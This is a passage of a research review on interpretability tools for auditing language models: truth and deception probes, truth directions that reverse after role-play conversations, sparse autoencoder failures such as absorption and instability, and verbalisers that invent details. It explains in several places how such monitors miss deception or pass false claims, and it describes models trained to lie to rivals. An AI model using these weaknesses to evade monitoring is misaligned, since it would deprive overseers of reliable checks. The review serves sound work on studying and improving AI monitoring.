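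An auditor looking for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of ordinary transcripts and only a few bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with 1 to 10 positive examples. For the five best probe types, using all the negative examples, instead of only as many as there were positives, raised the average AUROC by 0.045 on a spam task and 0.055 on an honesty task. With 50 or more positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared. When a language model wrote enough imitations to double the number of positive examples, the average AUROC rose by another 0.026, but adding ten or twenty times as many imitations made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the imitations' style.

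These results are encouraging for monitoring, but spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and the honesty task's test examples came from the same benchmark as its training examples. If an auditor's few positive examples all come from one kind of conversation, a probe that performs well on that kind may not perform well on another.

### A factuality direction over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe's direction keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and made "yes" the correct answer for half of them. They gave the model each question twice, once with each answer, and saved its activations at the answer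 token. They then trained a regularised logistic regression on these activations to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

To summarise how well the direction separates the answers, they used a margin score, which adds up over all questions

φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer),

where φ is the probe's score before it becomes a probability. If "no" scores 3 and "yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores change places, it adds −5. Because the margin is a difference, anything that a conversation adds equally to both answers cancels out. Simple interference from the topic of a conversation therefore can't turn the margin negative.

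The first test was a short conversation in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model answers two questions with the opposite of the right answer. The probe was trained on questions with no preceding conversation, and at first it cleanly separated correct from incorrect answers to new questions. After the opposite-day exchanges, it scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

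Lampinen and colleagues suspected that these directions represented the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the correct one. So they trained a second factuality probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day conversation. In the opposite-day examples the expected answer is wrong, so a direction for expected answers would fail on them. They used the second probe's more robust direction in the rest of the main experiments.

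They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. After each, the researchers tested general factual questions and questions about the conversation's subject, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

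The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the conversation's subject, it became negative, meaning that incorrect answers scored as more factual than correct ones along the robust direction. This pattern appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as factuality could be decoded reliably, and persisted in later layers. The reversal also occurred for questions about chakras, not only for questions about a model's consciousness, where the "correct" answer is debatable.

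The model's own answers changed too. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 95% after either conversation. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions and from 78% to zero on the chakra questions.

The researchers varied the conversations to see what caused the reversal:

- When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as similar as possible, the result was much the same as in the replay.
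- In a scripted argument between two language models about their own consciousness, the margin went back and forth as Gemma took each side.
- After the model wrote a science-fiction story, there was much less change, even when the story was about a language model with the same name becoming conscious.
- When they added a final exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier answers, the margin moved much of the way back but stayed negative.

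The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. The researchers reproduced only the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, because that model answered the harder questions too unreliably to test.

They also steered the model with a separate direction, taken from the token just before the answer. With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, adding it made "yes" less likely on questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, adding it again made "yes" more likely.

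### Why the answers changed places

Certain answers changed position along the direction, but it still separated most facts correctly. If its meaning had changed in general from "factual" to "not factual", the general questions would have reversed as well. The steering result is better evidence for a change in meaning, since the same vector had opposite effects on behaviour. However, this occurred in only one of the two conversations, and Lampinen and colleagues caution that the result concerns a different direction at a different token.

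Another explanation is that the probe had always tracked something that usually accompanies factuality, rather than factuality itself. The opposite-day training makes it unlikely that the probe simply tracked the expected answer, but it could have tracked something else, such as what the character in the conversation believes. Someone playing the opposite-day game knows the real answers and says the reverse, so a direction for the character's beliefs would have fitted all of the training data. The character in the chakra conversation seems to mean what it says, so the same direction would reverse on chakras but not on the speed of sound.

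Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model adopts a role. This fits the argument between two models, where the margin followed whichever side Gemma was playing. It also fits the small effect of stories, which describe a character without making the model speak as one, and explains why replayed conversations worked as well as real ones. Lampinen and colleagues therefore avoid saying that the model's beliefs had changed.

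The role explanation is the most convincing of the three, and it is compatible with the probe never having tracked plain factuality. If the direction stands for "true according to the current character", its meaning stayed the same throughout, and the researchers mislabeled it because they chose the label from contexts where the character's opinions matched the facts. An auditor has the same problem either way, because a monitor labeled "factual" would pass false claims in exactly those conversations where the model had taken on a role that makes them. The experiments cover few conversations, though, and don't show whether the factuality direction affects the answers.

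Context affects truth directions in more ordinary settings as well. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a probe's output for a statement changed when supporting or contradicting sentences came before it. A good truth probe should respond to relevant evidence, but these probes often also responded to sentences that should have made no difference. The researchers also moved the activation for a premise along the truth direction, and the results suggested that the premise's position helped determine where the model placed the conclusion along that direction.

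In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) subtracted the activation before a false completion of each statement from the activation before a true one. They did this with and without relevant background text, and measured the angle between the two differences. In all four models they tested, the differences were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, but never coincided. The angle was larger when the background text contradicted what the model had learned in training.

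However, the models in this study produced true and false completions because they were instructed to support or refute the statement. For any one statement, relabelling "true" and "false" as "support" and "refute" either changes neither difference or reverses both, so the angle between the two differences stays the same. The measurement therefore can't show whether background text changes how the model represents truth or how it represents the instruction.

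### Training on more contexts

If two properties agree in all of a probe's training examples, researchers can add examples where they differ. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied this in a game where a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

Suppose one number in an activation is 1 or −1 depending on the true bit, and another is 3 or −3 depending on the answer the game requires. With an ally, the two numbers always have the same sign, so the activation is (1, 3) or (−1, −3). A regularised probe trained on these examples points along (1, 3). With a rival, a true bit of 1 gives (1, −3), which scores 1 − 9 = −8, and a bit of 0 scores 8. The probe is wrong every time, even though the first number always matches the true bit. If the training data include both allies and rivals, the probe points along (1, 0) and is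 always right.

Jayabahu found the same pattern in Gemma-2-9B after rewarding the model for playing the game well. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes with perfect scores on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival examples, so success in one kind of context did not establish which property each probe had detected.

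The prompt states the bit in this game, so the successful probe may be detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt rather than anything like a belief. Steering with the probe's direction changed at most 2 in 1,000 of the trained Gemma model's answers at the strengths Jayabahu tried. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a direction learned on the simpler game fell to an AUROC of 0.282, though a probe trained on the new task reached 1.000. Training on both allies and rivals had separated truth from the required answer only within the simpler game.

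Training a probe on more varied data gives some reason to expect a more general direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested truth probes across several kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one kind often failed on others, and one trained on "expectation inverted" lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on several other kinds, where chance is 0.5. But a probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them, so a shared direction existed even though the narrower probes missed it. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that training on four writing styles was enough for deception probes to work on styles they had not seen. However, some of those probes detected that the prompt called for deception, whether or not the model went on to deceive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on personas that assert falsehoods,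 and it also treats training data as the main difference between the probes.

A probe that fails in a new context shows only that its own direction was wrong for that context, so Lampinen and colleagues' results don't prove that models have no stable direction for truth. Researchers can look for one by training a probe on more contexts, but they can include only the contexts they have thought of, and they need correct labels for each. When Lampinen and colleagues added the context that had fooled their first probe, the improved direction still reversed in the next two conversations they tried.

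### Separating context from new information

The problem may be harder for SAEs than for probes, because nobody labels contexts when training an SAE. An SAE's training loss is a sum over tokens, so reordering the tokens wouldn't change it. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimising such a loss amounts to assuming that the features active at one token are independent of those at other tokens, and that the number of active features doesn't tend to grow or shrink over a text.

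Lubana and colleagues found that activations in language models fit neither assumption. The activations of the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation, and the number of dimensions along which activations varied grew steadily with position in the text. They also proved that if a state varies along more dimensions than the number of entries the SAE may use, some neighbouring states must get different sets of active entries. An auditor who compared only the lists of active entries could then mistake a small change in the state for a change of subject.

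Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

xₜ = predictable part + new part.

An attention layer computes the part of each activation that is predictable from earlier tokens, and a sparse code like an SAE's describes the remainder. Only the remainder has to be sparse and independent from one token to the next.

Lubana and colleagues trained this method and ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. The new method and the best SAE both explained 79% of the variance on web text, but they grouped the tokens of a story differently. The tokens formed groups that matched the story's events when compared by the predictable part, whereas they grouped mostly by word when compared by SAE codes, with each "and" close to the others wherever it occurred.

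The method also did better on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "the old" is the subject and "man" is the verb. The predictable parts linked the words according to this reading, while the SAE codes reflected the misleading reading, in which "old" describes "man".

Some of this follows from the design, since neighbouring tokens have almost the same past and a component computed from the past will therefore change smoothly whatever the text is about. The match with events and sentence structure is more informative, because smoothness alone wouldn't put the boundaries in the right places. An SAE's assumptions don't prevent its codes from reflecting context, since related activations can still produce related codes. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the SAE codes scored 0.35 to 0.37 against the slowly changing half of the activations and 0.54 against the fast-changing half. The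 predictable part scored 0.75 against the slow half and 0.18 against the fast half.

Lampinen and colleagues cite Lubana and colleagues' work to support their warning that a dictionary entry may not mean the same thing throughout a conversation. The work supports the slightly different point that the entries active at one token leave out much of what the earlier text contributed. A role that a model took on several exchanges ago should belong mostly to the predictable part of the activation, so a method that separates this part from the rest might help distinguish "true" from "true according to this character". However, Lubana and colleagues tested for the structure of stories, sentences and dialogues, not for truth.

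## Whether feature dictionaries find the model's own units

A dictionary entry can be active on thousands of inputs and have a clear label without being a unit that the model uses. The pattern it captures may come from the inputs, since activations carry patterns from the inputs whether or not later layers use them. It may also come from the fitting method. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active entries, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* treats recovering any particular structure as a separate goal.

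### Features of the activations or of the model

In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that methods which study one layer's activations in isolation will probably find "features of the activations", which describe how the activations are distributed, instead of "features of the model", the units the model computes with. They suggested looking for features of the model by finding the division that makes the whole network's causal graph as simple as possible.

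One example is a network that takes two numbers as input. In the data, the two numbers always lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats them as unrelated. Anyone who studied its activations would find the curve, even though the network doesn't use it.

Another example, in simplified form, is a network with two neurons that computes the size of a number x and ignores its sign. One neuron computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds them. An input of 3 gives the state (3, 0), an input of −3 gives (0, 3), and both lead to the output 3. An SAE with the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) would rebuild every state exactly with a single active entry. Someone looking at the inputs that activate each entry would correctly label them "positive" and "negative". But the next layer reads only the direction (1, 1), so the sign of x has no effect on the rest of the network.

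The same problem arises with the four coloured shapes, where a four-entry SAE does best by giving each picture its own entry. Later layers might use colour and shape separately, or they might respond to each picture as a whole. The activations are the same in both cases, so no method based on activations alone can determine which division the network uses.

One way to test whether the model uses a feature is to change it and see what happens to the output. When Templeton and colleagues changed the entries for the Golden Gate Bridge and for code errors, the output changed in ways that fitted the labels, which would not happen if the model didn't use those directions. But the intervention has to test the specific claim being made. In the two-neuron network, setting the "positive" entry to zero on the input 3 changes the output from 3 to 0, so the entry looks important. Moving its strength to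 the "negative" entry leaves the output at 3, and only this second test shows that the network doesn't distinguish between the two entries.

Interventions on single entries also don't show how entries work together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) describes a test that removes the contributions of selected entries, separately and together, and checks whether the separate effects add up to the joint effect. They may not add up, even though the decoder adds directions, because later layers can make the effects reinforce or suppress each other.

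The Apollo researchers recommended methods that include more of the computation, such as transcoders, which predict a processing step's output. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. A transcoder for the two-neuron network would still need one feature for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, but both would write the same output, so a researcher could see that the output doesn't preserve the distinction. However, a transcoder for one step can't show which parts of that step's output later layers use. The Apollo researchers also doubted that any public method in its basic form could handle all of their examples.

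### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from features they chose. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths.

They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Each had the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active entries. BatchTopK limits the number of active entries across a whole batch of activations, so one activation can use more entries than another. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which the first part must rebuild the activations on its own. For each true feature, they found the closest dictionary direction and measured the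 cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match with similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about three in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common. Missing a rare feature adds little to the average error that training minimises, so SAEs tend not to learn it. This matters to auditors because the behaviour they are looking for may also be rare.

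An SAE can explain most of the variance with the wrong directions because its dictionary has 3,200 entries in only 100 dimensions. These entries can be combined in so many ways that, for almost any activation, the encoder can find 20 whose sum is fairly close.

When features were equally common, TopK recovered 32 features per dimension without any labels, which is what researchers hoped SAEs could do. The activations therefore contained enough information to identify the features, so the other three failed because of how they were built or trained. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

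They also call TopK's success an artefact of the simplified test, because it didn't carry over to real activations. But on real activations they could only compare benchmark scores, which don't measure recovery. On SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations whose features are correlated and form hierarchies, TopK with 100 active entries reached an average similarity of 0.83 to the true features, compared with 0.38–0.50 for the other three. TopK therefore still did best on a harder test, although it no longer recovered the features almost perfectly.

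Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found the same gap between reconstruction and recovery in SAEs trained on artificial features, some of which occurred only with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median similarity between a learned direction and the closest true feature was only 0.5–0.7, and the SAEs activated about ten times as many entries as there were active features. Theory had predicted that the SAEs would merge features that occur together, but they did not do this either. What a loss function favours in theory may therefore be a poor guide to what training produces.

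### Partly random dictionaries

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three versions in which one part stayed random or close to it. The first fixed the decoder's directions at random values. The second, called "soft-frozen", let each direction move during training but kept its similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The third fixed the encoder's weights at random values, except for the thresholds for activity. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned the model's features, trained SAEs should do much better than all three.

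The main results come from a layer near the middle of Gemma-2-2B:

| Test | Trained SAE | Best partly random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model predicts, from an entry's description, whether a text activates the entry. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best entry predicts a labelled property. Random guessing would score 0.5 on both. Causal editing tests whether changing entries can alter one fact without altering others, for example by changing the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while its answer for the language Parisians speak remains French.

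The last column combines different dictionaries because Korznikov and colleagues chose the best random version for each test. The 0.69 on probing came from fixed random directions, which explained only 57% of the variance and scored 0.55 on editing. The 0.73 on editing came from the soft-frozen version, which scored 0.66 on probing. Across three layers of two models, trained SAEs did significantly better than the random versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so training improves the scores, though often not by much.

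The random versions were also partly learned. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6, so it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature. When only the directions are random, the encoder can still learn when each entry should be active. The interpretability and probing tests depend only on when entries are active, so a good encoder could do well on both with meaningless directions. With a random encoder, the probing score fell to 0.64, and only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

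Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits the learned component to about 0.31. The soft-frozen dictionary still scored 0.68 on editing and 0.64 on probing, so a dictionary can evidently score well without the right directions.

The tests therefore don't show that an SAE has found the model's features, but they don't show that it has found none either. If a dictionary with mostly random directions scores 0.87 for interpretability, a trained dictionary's score of 0.90 is weak evidence that its directions are right and no evidence that they are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs. Their work also doesn't undermine more specific evidence, such as the close counterpart in a second model to Bricken and colleagues' Arabic entry.

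Some of the tests are better than others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the metrics in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, partly by training 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Sparse probing ranked these SAEs in roughly the right order. For features the dictionaries were large enough to cover, its rank correlation with the recovery of true features was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of entries the probe could use. But the scores reached a ceiling early. With 16 entries, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, although the average similarity between their directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

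Chanin recommends abandoning two other metrics, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation. At some settings, both gave SAEs worse scores the longer they trained. Spurious Correlation Removal, which tests whether deleting dictionary entries can remove a bias from a classifier, also gave a dictionary of the true features a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

### Splitting and absorption

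The size of a dictionary affects which features appear in it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from Bricken and colleagues' work, in which a small dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three base64 entries, for letters, digits and encoded text, an effect called feature splitting.

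Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only divide up what smaller ones already contain. They moved entries from larger GPT-2 SAEs into smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. Some entries reduced the error, which means the smaller dictionary had missed information. Others increased it because they repeated what was already there. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, which split an entry for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among other parts. They conclude that no dictionary size is likely to give a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task.

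Splitting makes it hard to count a model's features, but the broad and narrow entries can both be useful, and the model might use both. The Einstein result doesn't show that the model lacks a feature for Einstein, because related features can have similar directions in the model itself.

Feature absorption is more dangerous for an auditor because an entry can look reliable and still miss obvious cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry in a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of the right words it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. Yet it was not active on the word "short", which the model could spell, because a separate entry for "short" had taken over its role. The "short" entry's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction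 only about a fifth as much as the main entry's did, but the "short" entry was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" entry, deleting that entry no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and "short" is (0, 1), so the word "short" gives (1, 1). Two separate entries rebuild it with strengths totaling 2, while one entry of length 1 pointing halfway between them needs a strength of only 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE loses nothing by combining them. In a simulation with four features, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found that an SAE recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with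 a second, the entry for the first absorbed the direction of the second.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not remove it. First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is always known, but many other properties also form hierarchies. An entry for deception could be inactive on a particular kind of deception that has its own entry, and an auditor who monitored only the general entry would miss that kind.

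### What changes between training runs

An SAE starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same activations can give different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched each entry in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in another. They counted the pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder weights had a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of entries were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 entries for a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% between dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Many of the entries without a counterpart still had good descriptions, so a clear label doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide activation space rather than as a list of the features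 the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 entries, and found that an entry reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Their dictionaries were smaller, and they required only the decoder directions to match. Most entries appeared in either nearly all of the runs or almost none. The stable entries carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones were rarer and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

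Together, though, the unstable entries covered much the same part of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. In two dimensions, for example, one run might learn (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another learns the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. The pairs share no direction, but they span the same plane. If the model has no preferred axes within such a subspace, the subspace is a better candidate for the model's own unit than any single direction in it.

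To reduce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to initialise a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable entries. But stability cannot answer the Apollo argument, because a pattern in the data that the model does not use could also recur in every run. Similar performance does not guarantee stability either, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) emphasises.

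### Massive activations

Researchers often study only the entries that matter most to a model's predictions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these entries were less stable than others in several models. They ranked entries by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random.

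The cause was massive activations, extremely large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions and at a few tokens. They can put up to 99.9% of an activation's variance along a single direction. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction in many equally good ways. For example, it can rebuild the activation (10, 0) with one entry along (1, 0) at strength 10, or with two entries along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) at strength 6.25 each, because their second components cancel. Different runs learn different combinations. Removing one of the entries breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, which makes the entry look important.

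This is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable entries carry most of the information, because the entries that rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of the entries in use. Delisle and Tan also found that, across the whole dictionary, important entries tended to be slightly more stable.

Massive activations also distort the variance explained. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Only about 0.11% of the total variance lies outside that direction, so missing a third of it lowers the variance explained by less than 0.04 percentage points.

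They tested three fixes:

- Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top-50 entries with a counterpart from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.
- Adding a small penalty on the size of the strengths raised the share in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. In the example above, the single entry has a total strength of 10 and the pair 12.5, so the penalty favours the single entry.
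- Leaving entries that partly align with the dominant direction out of the ranking gave 77.5–96% without any retraining.

The fixes improve the choice of important entries more than they improve the dictionary as a whole. Even with the dominant direction removed, only 44–68% of all entries had a counterpart in another run. Among SAE variants, TopK did best at recovering known features, but it was especially vulnerable to massive activations because it doesn't penalise large strengths. The older ReLU version does penalise them, and its top entries were stable in every model tested, but the same kind of penalty encourages absorption.

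### Hidden polysemanticity

Averages over a whole dictionary can also hide entries with more than one meaning. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and grouped their entries by dominance, the average share of an activation's total strength that an entry accounts for. For each entry they sampled, a language model read the entry's description and tried to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the entry. One text came from the low part of the entry's activation range, one from the middle and one from the top, so a description that fitted only the strongest examples would do badly.

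The language model ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of entries and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. The difference between the two groups is small and was not significant for two of the seven SAE variants, but it suggests that the entries that contribute most to a reconstruction are no easier to interpret than the others, and may be slightly harder.

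The dominant entries were also more likely to duplicate one another. Zhang and Wang use the term feature sharding for several entries that write nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one entry was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active on 316 and 57 tokens in the sample, with only 7 in common. Their directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations on a set of test prompts made the same next word, "aim", more likely by a similar amount. Labels based on when these entries are active would make them look like separate features, much like "positive" and "negative" in the two-neuron network, even though their effects on the model largely overlap. Zhang and Wang recommend checking the dominant entries separately for unclear descriptions and near-duplicate directions before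 using a dictionary to trace or change what a model does.

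## Whether verbal descriptions report what a state contains

Verbalisers are language models, so they can draw on what they learned in training to write plausible text about almost anything. The content of a fluent description may therefore not come from the activation, just as a dictionary entry with a clear label may not be one of the model's own units. The case for reading whole states depends on how much of what verbalisers write comes from the state.

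Suppose a state records that the user is from Texas and is angry. If the verbaliser writes that the user is from Dallas, it invents a detail, which may be false. If it writes that the user is from the US state whose capital is Austin, that is true but includes an inference the model under study may never have made. If it writes only that the user is from Texas, it omits the anger. An auditor can often catch a false detail by checking the transcript, but the transcript doesn't show what the model inferred or what the description left out.

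### What a verbaliser already knows

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether verbalisers provide information that someone could get from a model's activations but not by prompting the model. The first tests used tasks from earlier papers, such as naming a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, a verbaliser trained on the LatentQA data was right 64% of the time on average. The same model also averaged 64% when it received only the input text, without activations. With Ministral 8B, the verbaliser averaged 61% and the model given only the text averaged 68%.

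They also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations. Answers based on the recovered text were about as accurate as the verbaliser's on most tasks. A verbaliser could therefore do well on these tasks by working out the input and answering from general knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also gives this problem as a reason activation oracles are hard to evaluate.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the target model on facts the verbaliser had never seen, such as the favourite foods of invented people. When the attributes were also invented, both verbalisation methods they tested scored zero on all six. In another version, Li and colleagues used realistic attributes but shuffled them so that they no longer fitted the names. Verbalisers that read this model's activations guessed the original, stereotypical attributes more often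 than the shuffled ones the model had learned.

The next experiment reversed the arrangement, so that the verbaliser had learned the facts and the target model hadn't. A verbaliser that reported only what was in the target model's activations should score zero, but the LatentQA verbaliser was right 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the verbaliser was clearly using facts it had learned itself.

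Verbalisers can sometimes report facts specific to the target model. In the secret-word tests, activation oracles often find the target model's secret word, which general knowledge doesn't reveal. The secret words are ordinary ones that the oracle has already learned, whereas Li and colleagues' invented attributes were new to the verbaliser. A verbaliser may detect that a familiar concept is active more easily than it can report a fact it never learned.

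Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions can also reveal things the target model fails to report about its input. They gave Qwen3-8B texts and asked it for the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried for each question, Qwen was more accurate when given an NLA's descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. This answers the complaint that descriptions only repeat what prompting the model would reveal. However, the verbaliser is a trained copy of Qwen, so it may have inferred the answer itself from clues in the activation.

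### Themes and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text to measure false details in its descriptions. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from each description and compared them with the text. Claims about the theme were correct more often than claims about names, and claims about specific details such as quotations were correct least often. On a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were still related to the text.

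Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for themes and trust a detail more when it recurs. This seems sensible for claims about the text, but they did not test whether it works for claims about what the model is thinking. If a verbaliser tends to attribute suspicion or deception to models, it could repeat the same false claim at many tokens.

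*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) offers a likely explanation for the false details. The study examined a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that reads one token's activation from a late layer. Probes recovered specific facts from these activations only about a third as well as they recovered the general topic. If the activation contains the gist of a passage but few of its details, a verbaliser trained to write specific descriptions must fill some in.

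### Why good reconstruction doesn't prove a description true

An NLA's training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. If the verbaliser and reconstructor for the four coloured shapes both learned to use "circle" for squares and "square" for circles, the verbaliser would describe the red square, (3, 1), as "a red circle", and the reconstructor would turn this back into (3, 1). The variance explained would be 1, although every description would give the wrong shape. The verbaliser could also add "drawn in chalk" to every description without lowering the variance explained, provided the reconstructor ignored it.

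*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* distinguishes the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains what the state does. In its example, a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the description includes the interpretation that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, substituting a false interpretation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the reconstruction.

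Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the score responds somewhat to truth. Deleting a true claim about the text increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one, though both differences were noisy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that one would expect the same order if the reconstructor responded to closeness in topic, since true claims are usually the closest. The rate of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training while reconstruction improved, so the objective doesn't seem to do much to reduce them.

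*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this more directly with descriptions of 40 conversations, again from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. It used the reconstructor to compare how well two descriptions fitted an activation. The conversation's own description fitted better than one of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original fitted better only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), compared with 50% for guessing.

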